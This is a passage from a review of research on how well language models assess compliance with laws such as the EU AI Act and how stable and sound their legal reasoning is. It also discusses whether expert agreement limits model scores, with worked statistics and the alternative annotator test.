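Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the experts, differing from them by more than one point on only seven of the 120 excerpts. Its agreement score of 0.863 is not directly comparable with the experts' 0.651, because it measures agreement with the experts' median score rather than between individual experts.

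GPT-5 made even fewer large errors. The published averages imply that it was more than a point off on at most three excerpts, each time more lenient than the experts. Gemini's seven large errors were each exactly two points, and in five of them it was stricter than the experts. A company that mainly wants to avoid missing breaches might therefore prefer Gemini, since an unnecessary warning usually does less harm than an unrepaired breach.

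Marino and colleagues also tested whether a model could stand in for one of the experts. They left out one expert at a time and checked whether the model's scores or that expert's were closer to the other experts' scores. On a subset of 60 excerpts scored by three experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. With only three experts, one of them unusually strict or lenient, a model could pass more easily than it would against a larger panel.

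Marino and colleagues tested two versions of Saul, an open model trained further on legal texts, and both did worse than all ten general models. The larger version had a kappa of 0.596 and the smaller had 0.183. Both versions are older and smaller than the leading general models, so the result is not a fair test of legal training.

### Lenient models

Six of the ten models matched the experts' score exactly on fewer than 53% of excerpts, but the direction of their errors varied widely. OpenAI's o3 mini scored above the median expert on 54.2% of the 120 excerpts and below on only two (1.7%).

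This leniency has a large effect on pass or fail decisions. When Marino and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as compliant, o3 mini had an F1 score of 0.736 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of 0.911. Because o3 mini hardly ever scored below the experts, it must have passed nearly everything they passed. Given its F1 score, this means the experts had failed around four in ten of the excerpts it passed.

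A preference for OpenAI's writing style can't explain the whole pattern. An OpenAI model wrote the excerpts, so o3 mini might have favoured writing that resembled its own. But GPT-5 and o3, also from OpenAI, were slightly stricter than the experts, while xAI's Grok 3 mini was nearly as lenient as GPT-4o or slightly more lenient.

Marino and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o less lenient by changing its prompt. They replaced the standard request for "rigorous but fair" scores with one for "harsh but fair" scores. With the new prompt, GPT-4o scored an average of 0.13 points above the experts, down from 0.46, but its kappa also fell from 0.775 to 0.722, and its average error grew from 0.56 to 0.64 points.

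The harsher prompt reduced GPT-4o's rank correlation with the experts from 0.842 to 0.791. Lowering every score by about the same amount would have left the ranking much the same, so GPT-4o must have marked down some excerpts that the experts thought well of. With the standard prompt, it had ranked the excerpts almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rank correlation was 0.856, and its problem was mostly where it set the pass mark. Users might do better to keep the standard prompt and require a 5 for a pass, after checking the model's scores against a sample that experts have labelled.

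Taking a majority vote among several models would not necessarily help. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.92 with Grok 3 mini and 0.87 with o3 mini, both higher than any model's kappa with the experts. These three models would mostly give the same lenient verdicts, and their near-unanimity could make those verdicts look more reliable than they are.

### Whether the planted breaches were too easy to find

A language model wrote the test documents, so the results might not carry over to real ones. To make the excerpts realistic, Marino and colleagues interviewed six other compliance experts about the material that assessors use, and revised their prompts with help from some of the annotators. Their early, shorter prompts had produced breaches that were far too obvious. The annotators rated how plausible each excerpt was as a real company's documentation, and gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 77% of cases.

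The experts' compliance scores suggest that the documents, though plausible, contained breaches that were easy to spot. If Marino and colleagues spread the compliant excerpts evenly across the eight uses, each use had five, which received 15 expert scores in total. The experts gave between 13 and 15 scores of 5 for every use, so most of the 5s probably went to the compliant excerpts and very few to those with a planted breach.

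This affects how much a high weighted kappa means. A hypothetical assessor who can tell which excerpts contain a planted breach, but not how serious it is, might give all of those a 2 and everything else a 5. If the experts' median was 5 on all 40 compliant excerpts, and their medians on the other 80 were spread like their individual scores below 5, this assessor's kappa would be about 0.82, higher than that of seven of the ten models. On this estimate, the kappas mostly measure whether a model can separate the two groups, and are much less informative about whether it can judge a borderline case.

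SafeRoute illustrates why separating the groups may be easy. Its documentation discloses that the data is unrepresentative, gives figures for the effect and explains that attempts to fix it fell short. A real provider would have little reason to write this, and might not have noticed the bias. One expert was suspicious because the documentation gave precise figures for the bias but none for the effect of the corrective measures, which the expert said "felt intentional".

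GPT-4o also did fairly well without the text of the law. When Marino and colleagues gave it only the article's number, its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654, still above o3 mini's score with the full text. GPT-4o may have learned the Act in training. It may also have recognized poor engineering practice, which would be enough to find many of these breaches but would not help with a well-built system that breaks a specific rule.

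The test also put the models at a disadvantage because they had only the material in the prompt, while the experts could look up technical terms and consult legal commentaries. Marino and colleagues recommend testing models that can search the web or a legal database. Such models might match the experts more closely, particularly on articles whose meaning depends on other parts of the Act.

It is harder to tell how the panel's limited experience affected the results. Marino and colleagues broadened their selection criteria because few specialists in the Act were willing and able to do so much annotation. Specialists might have agreed more with one another, or they might have noticed problems that both the panel and the models missed, in which case the models would have scored lower for the same answers.

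Each excerpt also covers a single article and is complete from the start. In interviews, compliance experts told Marino and colleagues that a real assessment is a long exchange with lawyers and engineers, in which the assessor asks for more evidence. AIReg-Bench omits this exchange, as did nearly all the audit experiments. Marino and colleagues call the benchmark a starting point for tracking progress, not proof that models are ready for legal practice, and they have invited companies to share anonymized documentation for a more realistic test.

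*AIReg-Bench* describes its dataset as a snapshot of September 2025. According to *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), the EU has since amended the Act through the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026 and brought new deadlines and prohibitions. The ten models tested are also out of date. They all date from 2025 or earlier, and there seem to be no published AIReg-Bench results for their successors.

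### Checking documents for missing information

In an earlier study, *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) assembled draft documentation from IBM's public tutorials for two working high-risk applications, one for approving credit and one for predicting medical spending. They turned the Act's documentation requirements into a checklist of 65 questions. The credit draft lacked the information to answer 35 of them, and the medical draft lacked it for 32. Neither draft described a risk management system, for example.

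Sovrano and colleagues compared automated assessments with those of three legal experts. ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 did poorly when assessing the documentation on their own, especially when the document was long. A tool called DoXpert did better. For each question, it finds the most relevant paragraphs, gives ChatGPT only those, and then scores how thoroughly they answer it. Its scores had a moderate, statistically significant correlation with the experts' judgments.

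These versions of ChatGPT are very old, and current models handle long documents far better. A more lasting problem is that a checklist mostly tests whether the documentation covers a subject. SafeRoute's documentation would do well on questions about data because it explains its gaps in detail, yet none of the experts thought the system likely to comply with Article 10. DoXpert's scoring also rewards deeper explanations, so a provider could improve its score by describing a weak safeguard more fully.

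Checking for missing information could still save lawyers time. It is also closer to what a provider needs early on, when the documentation is too incomplete for anyone to judge the system.

### Expert reviews of compliance tools

Cappelli et al. (2026), in *Evaluating GenAI for automated EU AI Act compliance against human experts*, built a compliance checker that combines a generative model with a search of legal documents. They tested it on use cases including algorithmic hiring, medical diagnosis, city traffic management and facial recognition in shops. In both automated analysis and expert review, it was effective at identifying the main obligations, and particularly at assessing risk levels and suggesting improvements. It was less effective on highly technical questions and cases involving several laws.

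The experts saw the checker as useful before an audit, and praised its legal reasoning and transparency. Their feedback is a different kind of evidence from AIReg-Bench's. An expert who reviews a finished answer may accept conclusions they would not have reached alone, and may overlook a duty the answer leaves out. The same problem affects the lawyers' review in *MAUD*. Having experts judge the same cases independently would be a stricter test of whether the checker can do their work.

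*PASTA* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to this. Three freelance compliance experts judged model cards, short documents in which developers describe their models, against 18 articles from the EU AI Act and California's consumer privacy law. The researchers compared their tool's scores with the experts' consensus. The test used only three model cards, so a tool that did well on it could still fail on an unfamiliar kind of system. There seem to be no comparable tests for AI laws outside the EU.

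### Knowing the Act and applying it

Virgolin and colleagues, who work for the regulatory consultancy regenold and its partner Unlayer AI, tested newer models' knowledge of the Act. They wrote 110 questions, each with a list of points that a correct answer must include. They gave the questions to five specialized compliance assistants and three general systems, two of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers. A person checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with all of them.

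When GPT-5.5 could consult excerpts from the Act, it made every required point on 89.4% of the questions. The best specialized assistant did so on 90.3%, a difference of about one question. Two of the five specialized assistants still beat all the general systems on the overall score, which also counts speed, brevity and citation precision. The other three did not, so a company that buys a specialized assistant may get worse answers than from a general model with access to the text.

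Most systems gave a wrong answer to a question about a contractor that runs a region's gas supply. The contractor licenses an AI system, adapts it to local data and puts it into service under its own brand. This makes it a provider under the Act, and because it also uses the system, it has a deployer's duties too. In 39 of 48 judgments, the answer failed to mention both sets of duties. An automated assessment based on such an answer could check every provider requirement correctly and still omit the deployer requirements.

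The question with the most failures is more debatable. It asked whether an AI system counts as high-risk if it only organizes information or removes duplicates for one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. The marking scheme required a clear "no" and rejected "not necessarily", so 45 of the 48 judgments were fails. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect the question writer's preference for a decisive answer.

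The rejected answer may be the better one. Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task, but a system for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people. Software that removes duplicate job applications would normally be exempt, but not if it also profiled the applicants, which the question does not rule out.

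## Whether models give stable answers and sound legal reasons

A system can match expert labels without interpreting any law, as the simple statistical model in the HIPAA study did. If a language model does interpret the text, its answer should not depend on whether a question ends "yes or no" or "no or yes", and it should be able to give reasons for the answer that a lawyer would accept.

### What doctrinal reasoning involves

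Finck thinks existing benchmarks fail to test doctrinal reasoning. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) applies this reasoning to the Act's accuracy and transparency rules, looking at their wording, context and purpose. It also draws on the recitals (explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) and preparatory documents. It uses no case law because the rules for high-risk systems are too new.

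The complaints portal from the first section shows what this adds to a verdict. The word "editable" does not settle whether a portal may lock the name and address fields of a draft. But the duty lasts until the complainant submits the form, which suggests the whole draft should stay editable until then. The purpose is presumably to let people correct mistakes, including a mistyped address. A lawyer could make these arguments in court, and the company could answer them.

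Finck also considers the lack of a benchmark for doctrinal reasoning a legal problem, since the AI Act requires "appropriate accuracy" of judicial AI. A regulator would need most of such a benchmark even if it tried to define that requirement by having experts review a sample of a system's opinions, because the experts would need agreed criteria for marking them.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues instead that LegalBench and similar tests measure legal reasoning well. It objects that lawyers have already turned the problems in these tests into clear questions, which someone without a lawyer cannot do. The two positions differ less than they seem to if "reasoning" means applying a clear rule to stated facts in one and arguing for a contested reading in the other.

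Some 2026 benchmarks come close to what Finck wants. *BenGER* (2026) tests subsumption, the German method of checking the facts of a case against each element of a rule. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026) tests whether models can recognize which of the four classic methods of interpretation (wording, context, history and purpose) a sentence uses in decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, but a model could do that without being able to construct such an argument.

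A fuller test would have to cover more of a judge's work. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* describes that work as including choosing the correct legal framework across jurisdictions and building arguments that respect the doctrine of the sources of law. Some questions would need more than one defensible answer, so that graders would have to mark the argument instead of the result.

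### When people mark the reasons

Poland's National Board of Appeal decides public procurement disputes, and its qualifying exam has multiple-choice questions and a written judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got up to 88.4% of the multiple-choice questions right when it had access to legal sources. Its written judgment scored only 37 out of 100, still the highest of any model tested, and the judges who marked it found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure. GPT-4.1 is now well out of date, but the gap shows that a high multiple-choice score can be a poor guide to written reasoning.

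Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. In these cases, the court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression and, if so, whether the interference was allowed by law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. GPT-5.4 received the facts, predicted whether the court had found a violation, and wrote an assessment. Three senior law students compared its assessments of 22 cases with the court's.

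The model covered 96% of the steps even without being told what they were. An expert's description of the steps raised the average score for comprehensiveness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. It did not improve the predictions, which were right in 82% of cases without the description and 77% with it, a difference of one case. Always predicting a violation would also have scored 77%. Answers with correct predictions averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness, and answers with wrong predictions averaged 4.20. Only about a dozen of the 60 marked answers had wrong predictions, too few to rule out a modest link between good reasons and correct results.

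*Tergek v Türkiye* concerned a restriction on printouts and photocopies sent to prisoners. The court accepted the restriction because staff could not reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages, a problem that published books do not raise. GPT-5.4 missed this practical point. It also wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" finding the interference unlawful, but moved on to the next step instead of concluding that there was a violation. The comparison was partly unfair because the court knew from the parties' submissions that nobody disputed lawfulness, while the model did not have this information.

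Raina and colleagues also had three models grade the assessments. The models agreed with one another more than the students did (alpha 0.41 against 0.09 for comprehensiveness), but their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that model graders are reliable but not valid. The students' low agreement weakens this conclusion. If 0.09 is the reliability of one student's score, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect grader's scores would correlate with that average at only about 0.48. Nearly all the students' scores were at the top of the scale, which helps explain their low alpha and makes any correlation with the models' scores harder to detect.

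In *BenGER*, a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, marked 30 solutions written by people. Its average mark was almost the same as that of three human reviewers, but the differences on individual solutions had a standard deviation of about 13 points. An automated grader could therefore be good enough to compare two groups of answers but still be unfair to many individual candidates.

### Nine ways to ask the same question

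Judge Newsom consulted a chatbot about the trampoline to learn how ordinary people use the word "landscaping". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that this approach assumes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can reliably supply it. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested the second assumption with 138 short insurance disputes. In one, a driver claims for a damaged GPS device under a policy that covers car "accessories".

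The researchers put each dispute to 15 models in nine versions. Some versions asked whether the policyholder was covered, with the possible answers in either order, and others asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered. The rest asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or to choose between options A and B. The facts and the policy were the same in every version, so the verdict should have been the same too.

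All nine versions produced the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a dispute. The models differed widely. GPT-4 accounted for five of those nine combinations, and gave the same verdict on at least eight versions in 68 of the 138 disputes. Because of how the versions are worded, a model that always answered "yes" or "A" without reading the dispute would split five to four every time. One of the smallest models, with a billion parameters, split five to four in 129 disputes.

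Some versions of the question would also confuse people, such as one asking whether they disagree that John is not covered. But even without the four versions whose verdicts most often differed from the rest, the verdicts were unanimous in only 33% of cases. A large Llama model's rate of "covered" verdicts changed by 46 percentage points when the statement it was asked to agree with changed from "covered" to "not covered". A party to a dispute could keep rewording the question until the model gave the answer that party wanted. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) raises a similar concern that parties could manipulate a model that assists a judge.

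Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models with more than 1,300 laypeople. GPT-4 came closest. It predicted the majority's verdict in 83% of disputes, using the cut-off that the researchers found worked best against the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one dispute, the policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source", and paint had leaked from a cracked bathtub. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover, but only 17% of people thought the leak was covered. The prompt had told GPT-4 to consider just the words "internal source", so it may have overlooked that paint is not water.

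The researchers chose models with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions, because Newsom's argument was about the huge amount of text that models learn from. The results are good evidence against that argument, but all of the models are now old, so the results are a poor guide to current ones.

### The same question twenty times

A model can also change its answer when the wording stays the same. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 500 questions based on US federal appeals that had split the judges two to one. OpenAI's o1 summarized each case in five paragraphs, with new names and the best arguments for each side. The researchers then asked three models 20 times which party should win, at a temperature of 0, the setting that minimizes randomness.

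| Model | Questions with at least one different answer | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The first column overstates how often a user would see answers change, because a question counts as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differs. Two runs on a random question would differ about 4% of the time if all of GPT-4o's unstable questions had split 19 to 1, and about 23% of the time if they had all split 10 to 10. Many of GPT-4o's splits were close to unanimous, so the true rate is probably in the lower half of that range.

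Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable, but it agreed with the court no more often than GPT-4o did. Agreement with the court is a weak test of correctness here because one judge in three had dissented.

A legal expert reviewed pairs of answers in which the same model had favoured different parties. The expert found none of the analysis unsound; the model had weighed the arguments differently. One commercial speech case depended on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary", and each of the three models sometimes found that it was and sometimes that it was not. This inconsistency looks much more like Hart's penumbra than the changes in verdict that occurred when a question contained the word "not".

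The limited evidence suggests that newer models are more stable, but not completely stable. On a sample of 50 questions, o1, with its temperature fixed at 1, gave conflicting answers to 28%, with a margin of error of 12 points. The 2026 models that Zhang and colleagues tested on confidentiality agreements also changed some answers when the format changed. There seem to be no published results for this year's leading models on either the appeal questions or the nine versions of the insurance disputes.

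### Models as appeal judges

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges and law students. An officer had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. Half the participants saw a precedent that required this proof, and half saw one that did not. The defendant was either remorseful and active in reconciliation or openly contemptuous of the tribunal.

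GPT-4o decided each version of the case 25 times, at a temperature that allowed some variation. The table shows the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the published differences between the groups.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding the conviction | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding the conviction | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
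| Reversing it | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Reversing it | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Posner and Saran infer that GPT-4o is a formalist, meaning it decides by legal rules and ignores considerations such as sympathy. They found largely the same pattern in many other models. They don't conclude that GPT-4o is the better judge, because its decisions resembled those of students, whom few people would consider qualified to judge. Legal realists think judges should sometimes depart from precedent for moral or practical reasons, and on that view GPT-4o's consistency could be a fault. Coan and Surden (2025) connect the apparent neutrality of models' legal analysis to formalists' hope, dating back at least to Jeremy Bentham, that law could be free of judges' subjectivity.

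The evidence that GPT-4o ignored sympathy is stronger than the evidence that it followed precedent. It upheld the conviction in 76% of runs even when precedent favoured reversal. Precedent changed its rate of upholding by 22 percentage points, compared with about 31 for the students. Posner and Saran acknowledge that GPT-4o may have a bias towards upholding convictions, which could also make it seem unaffected by sympathy. The full trial judgment and precedent did not fit in the model's memory, so it worked from its own summaries of both, which may have weakened the effect of precedent. The summaries cannot explain why it ignored sympathy, because it received the facts and briefs about the defendant in full.

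The judges' results are also uncertain. The 40% figure seems to represent four judges out of ten. When the defendant was sympathetic, judges upheld the conviction more often if precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran call this an anomaly, and it may be due to chance. The precedent was not binding, so even a formalist could depart from it. Remorse might also be legally relevant if a judge took it as evidence about the defendant's state of mind during the war.

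The written reasons make the comparison harder to interpret. No judge mentioned sympathy, although it appeared to affect their decisions. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite decision, perhaps because they had only an hour. GPT-4o's reasons always matched its verdicts, and 99% of them mentioned precedent, compared with 61% of the judges'.

But GPT-4o's reasons were not a reliable guide to its decisions either. When Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take this into account, it dismissed the defendant's good character as irrelevant. Its decisions also stopped depending on the precedent, yet 89% of its explanations still cited one.

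### Which facts support an outcome

Lawyers who explain a decision also have to say which facts it rests on. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) asked two human-rights experts to predict the outcomes of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and highlight the words that supported their predictions. The experts did this for each article that the applicant said the state had violated. The resulting dataset, RaVE, covers 76 case-article pairs.

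The experts agreed only weakly on which individual words to highlight. Kappa averaged 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. Out of about 2,800 words per pair, one expert highlighted 485 on average and the other 373. At a kappa of 0.24, selections of that size would share only about 150 words.

Xu and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of possible reasons for such disagreement. Some reasons have to do with the material:

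- **Genuine ambiguity.** More than one legal argument can justify an outcome, partly because the drafters of the European Convention on Human Rights kept it abstract on purpose.
- **The way the text was produced.** Court staff summarize the facts, and their accounts can be repetitive or inconsistent.
- **Missing context.** The experts wanted to know which allegation was the main one, and which part of an article it concerned.

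Others concern the annotators, who may be careless, struggle with the software, or bring personal experience and bias to the case. Xu and colleagues expected little carelessness because the experts had helped write the guidelines.

Their analysis suggests that the experts disagreed mainly because they lacked context. They may have been answering slightly different questions, rather than making mistakes or disagreeing about the law. Article 6, for example, contains several distinct fair-trial rights, and two experts with different rights in mind would highlight different facts. The court's public database made this worse because its list of allegations was incomplete for about a quarter of the cases. Better instructions might therefore raise agreement considerably.

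Alignment between models and experts was also low in every setting when Xu and colleagues tested the leading systems of the time for predicting outcomes, even though some systems predicted outcomes better than others. Researchers usually measure such alignment by calculating which words most affected a model's prediction, which is different from asking the model to explain its prediction. A chatbot's written reasons might look much more like an expert's.

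GPT-5.4 did better on a looser version of this test. Raina and colleagues compared the paragraphs of facts that the model cited with those the court cited. From the paragraphs it was shown, the model picked out 81% to 86% of the court's, and it never invented a paragraph number. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, while the court cited only about 13. A long list will usually include the important facts, so this result doesn't show that the model can tell which ones they are.

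### Whether human inconsistency excuses the models

Defenders of models can reply that human experts do no better. Trained annotators contradicted their own earlier labels, judges' decisions seemed to depend on a factor they never mentioned, and the RaVE experts highlighted largely different facts from one another. *Caveat Lector* (2024) adds that when a question allows several legal approaches, more than one of a model's conflicting answers may be viable. It also notes that the human answers used to check the model would themselves need checking.

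This is a good reply to anyone who would reject models just because their answers vary. On the split appeals, a model that favours each side some of the time does roughly what the judges did as a group. The judges' silence about sympathy also supports Posner's view that the reasons courts give publicly can differ from how judges really decide.

The comparison with lawyers is less convincing for the reworded insurance questions. Lawyers who change their minds about whether a restriction is "necessary" are responding to a real difficulty in the law, but a model that changes its answer when "yes" and "no" swap places is not. A litigant also gets only one hearing before a judge, but can put a question to a model hundreds of times and show the court only a favourable answer. Courts could reduce this risk by fixing the wording in advance and reporting the results of many runs.

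The reply also does not address cases in which models agree with each other more than people do. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 exam answers. All 29 agreed well where the marking rules were explicit (alpha 0.75). Where the rules gave no guidance, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range and only one came close to the minority's. A panel of these models would have looked more consistent than the examiners, and its marks would have given little sign that the rules allowed a second reading.

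It is still unknown how much worse models are than people at handling reworded questions, because the laypeople in the insurance study did not answer all nine versions. Giving all nine to lawyers, with a few weeks between versions, would provide that comparison.

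## Whether expert agreement sets a ceiling for models

Simple arithmetic shows that the rate at which experts agree does not always limit how high a model can meaningfully score. A common idea in language-processing research is that if two lawyers give the same answer to only 75% of questions, no model can meaningfully score above 75%. Such a ceiling would leave automated compliance checks little room to improve on people, because the experts who judged software against HIPAA and documentation against the AI Act agreed only moderately.

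### Where the idea came from

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen report that they and a professional literature-search service looked for the origin of the claim that agreement between annotators limits how well a machine can perform. They found six papers that made the claim, some by leading researchers, but none cited a source.

Resnik and Lin wrote that agreement "defines the upper limit on our ability to measure automated performance". Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim made the stronger claim that agreement figures are "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". The claim about measurement is more plausible, because unreliable labels make it hard to tell two good systems apart. But this does not rule out a system being more accurate than the people who wrote the labels.

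Boguslav and Cohen also found 20 systems, described in six papers, whose scores exceeded the agreement between their annotators. One detected lies in recordings of real trials, a task on which people did only slightly better than chance. The median score of the 20 systems was 0.84 and the median agreement was 0.75. Most of these counterexamples compare an F1 score with a chance-corrected agreement figure, which weakens them because the two measures are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. Boguslav and Cohen also searched specifically for systems that beat agreement, so their results can't show how common such systems are.

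### Three experts and one right answer

A worked example avoids the problem of mixed measures. Suppose every question has a right answer, yes or no, and each expert finds it with probability q = 0.85, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

A model that is always right agrees with an expert whenever that expert is right, which is 85% of the time. It therefore scores well above the supposed ceiling of 74.5%. Its score is higher still against the majority verdict of three experts, which is right whenever at least two of them are:

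q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

A less accurate model can also beat 74.5%. If it is right 85% of the time, like each expert, and the majority is right 93.9% of the time, the two match whenever both are right or both are wrong. That happens 0.85 × 0.939 + 0.15 × 0.061, or 80.7%, of the time.

| Scored against | Model as accurate as one expert | Model that is always right |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 74.5% | 85.0% |
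| Majority of three experts | 80.7% | 93.9% |
| Majority of five experts | 83.1% | 97.3% |

The model is exactly as good as the experts, but it agrees with the panel's majority verdict 80.7% of the time, while the experts agree with one another 74.5% of the time. The model's figure is higher only because a majority verdict contains fewer mistakes than one person's answers. Researchers who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that the model had beaten the experts by six points. If yes and no are equally common, the corresponding kappas are 0.61 and 0.49, which are "substantial" and "moderate" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale.

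The same comparison can make a worse model look equal to the experts. A model that is right 78% of the time matches the majority on about 74.5% of questions, the same as the experts' rate of agreement, but it makes nearly 50% more mistakes than an expert.

AIReg-Bench, by Marino and colleagues, reports an alpha of 0.651 among individual experts and a kappa of 0.863 between the best model and the median of three experts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A standard formula for averaging raters suggests that a similar fourth expert would score about 0.74 against the panel, if the median behaves like an average. On that rough estimate, about two-fifths of the gap between the reported figures comes from comparing the model with a median instead of with individual experts.

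Both models in the example are more accurate than their scores against the panel suggest. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related result, that accuracy against pooled human labels can be a lower bound on true accuracy. The bound holds in the example because the experts and the model make their mistakes independently.

### Simulated annotators

The example does not explain how a model could become more accurate than the people whose labels it learns from. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations to investigate this in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Each item was a single number, and two simulated annotators answered "yes" with a probability that rose with the number. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels, then answered for 100 new items. Its average kappa with each annotator was about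 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the two annotators.

The model did better because it had learned which answer was more likely for each number and always gave it, while the annotators' answers varied at random. This also casts doubt on an older claim in *Rule Writing or Annotation*, a study of people marking noun phrases, that each annotator's score against a reference is an effective upper bound for any system trained on that annotator's labels. If an annotator's errors are random, a system trained on enough of the labels can average them out and do better than the annotator.

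Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by giving the annotators different levels of strictness, varying their consistency, and withholding from the model some of the information they used. In some runs the model's own answers also varied at random. The model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in 46 of the 54 combinations. Differences in strictness increased its lead, because it learned a threshold between those of the two annotators, which put it closer to each of them than they were to each other. In all eight combinations where it lost, it lacked information that the annotators had.

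Real compliance checks may resemble the losing combinations more than the winning ones. A human assessor can question engineers and consult legal commentaries, while a model may see only an excerpt of the documentation. Most of the language models tested on legal tasks also received only instructions and no labels from the panel, so they could not learn a threshold between those of its strict and lenient members. A model in that position can be lenient, as o3 mini was on AIReg-Bench.

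Low agreement doesn't set a limit on model performance, but it is still a warning sign. Boguslav and Cohen found a correlation of 0.51 between agreement and system performance across all the systems they collected. When people disagree a lot, the task is often hard for software too, and the labels are unreliable for training and testing it.

### Leaving one expert out

Comparing both the model and the experts with the experts' majority verdict is unfair to the model, because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. In the worked example, an expert matches the majority of three about 87% of the time, compared with 80.7% for an equally accurate model. The two experts who helped produce the French Civil Code labels had this advantage over the models.

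The solution is to leave out one expert, then compare both the model and that expert with the remaining experts. In the example, both would match each remaining expert 74.5% of the time, which correctly shows that they are equally good. The researcher then repeats this for every expert, so the result doesn't depend on which one was left out.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test:

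1. For each item, calculate how closely the model and the left-out person each match the remaining people. For yes-or-no labels, this is the share of them who gave the same answer.
2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the left-out person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's figure, because people cost more, and test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the result.
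4. Repeat for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, none of them legal. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with some prompting method. Results also varied within a dataset. For photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour features, but the models did poorly on shape. A model could similarly pass on one article of a law and fail on another, so a single result for a whole statute may hide important differences.

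The allowance matters more than it might seem. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 when the people were experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In the worked example, the model and the left-out expert always tie if the other two disagree. If the model is right with probability a, the expert's figure exceeds the model's by

(0.7225 − 0.0225) × (0.85 − a) = 0.7 × (0.85 − a)

This is below 0.2 whenever a is above 0.564. Given enough questions, a model that was right only 57% of the time could replace experts who were right 85% of the time. A small test is harder to pass because the result must be statistically significant. With 100 questions, the model would need to be right about 70% of the time to have an even chance of beating a given expert. Even with an allowance of 0.1, 71% would be enough in a very large test. An allowance of 0.2 may be reasonable for cheap research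 labels, but it is far too generous for deciding whether a company has broken the law.

A model also passes more easily when the human annotators are poor. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose poor annotators to make a model look good, and they ask researchers to report how closely the annotators agreed and what training they had. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) acknowledges a milder form of this problem. Its coders had no training, practice round or discussion of differences, so they probably agreed less than a trained team would.

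### A version for larger pools of experts

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every item, which is difficult when experts are busy and expensive. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version without this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the model's label, and measures how much alpha changes across all the items. Repeating this many times shows how uncertain the result is. By default, the replacements may increase disagreement (1 − alpha) by at most 10%, so a panel with an alpha of 0.65 could fall no lower than 0.615.

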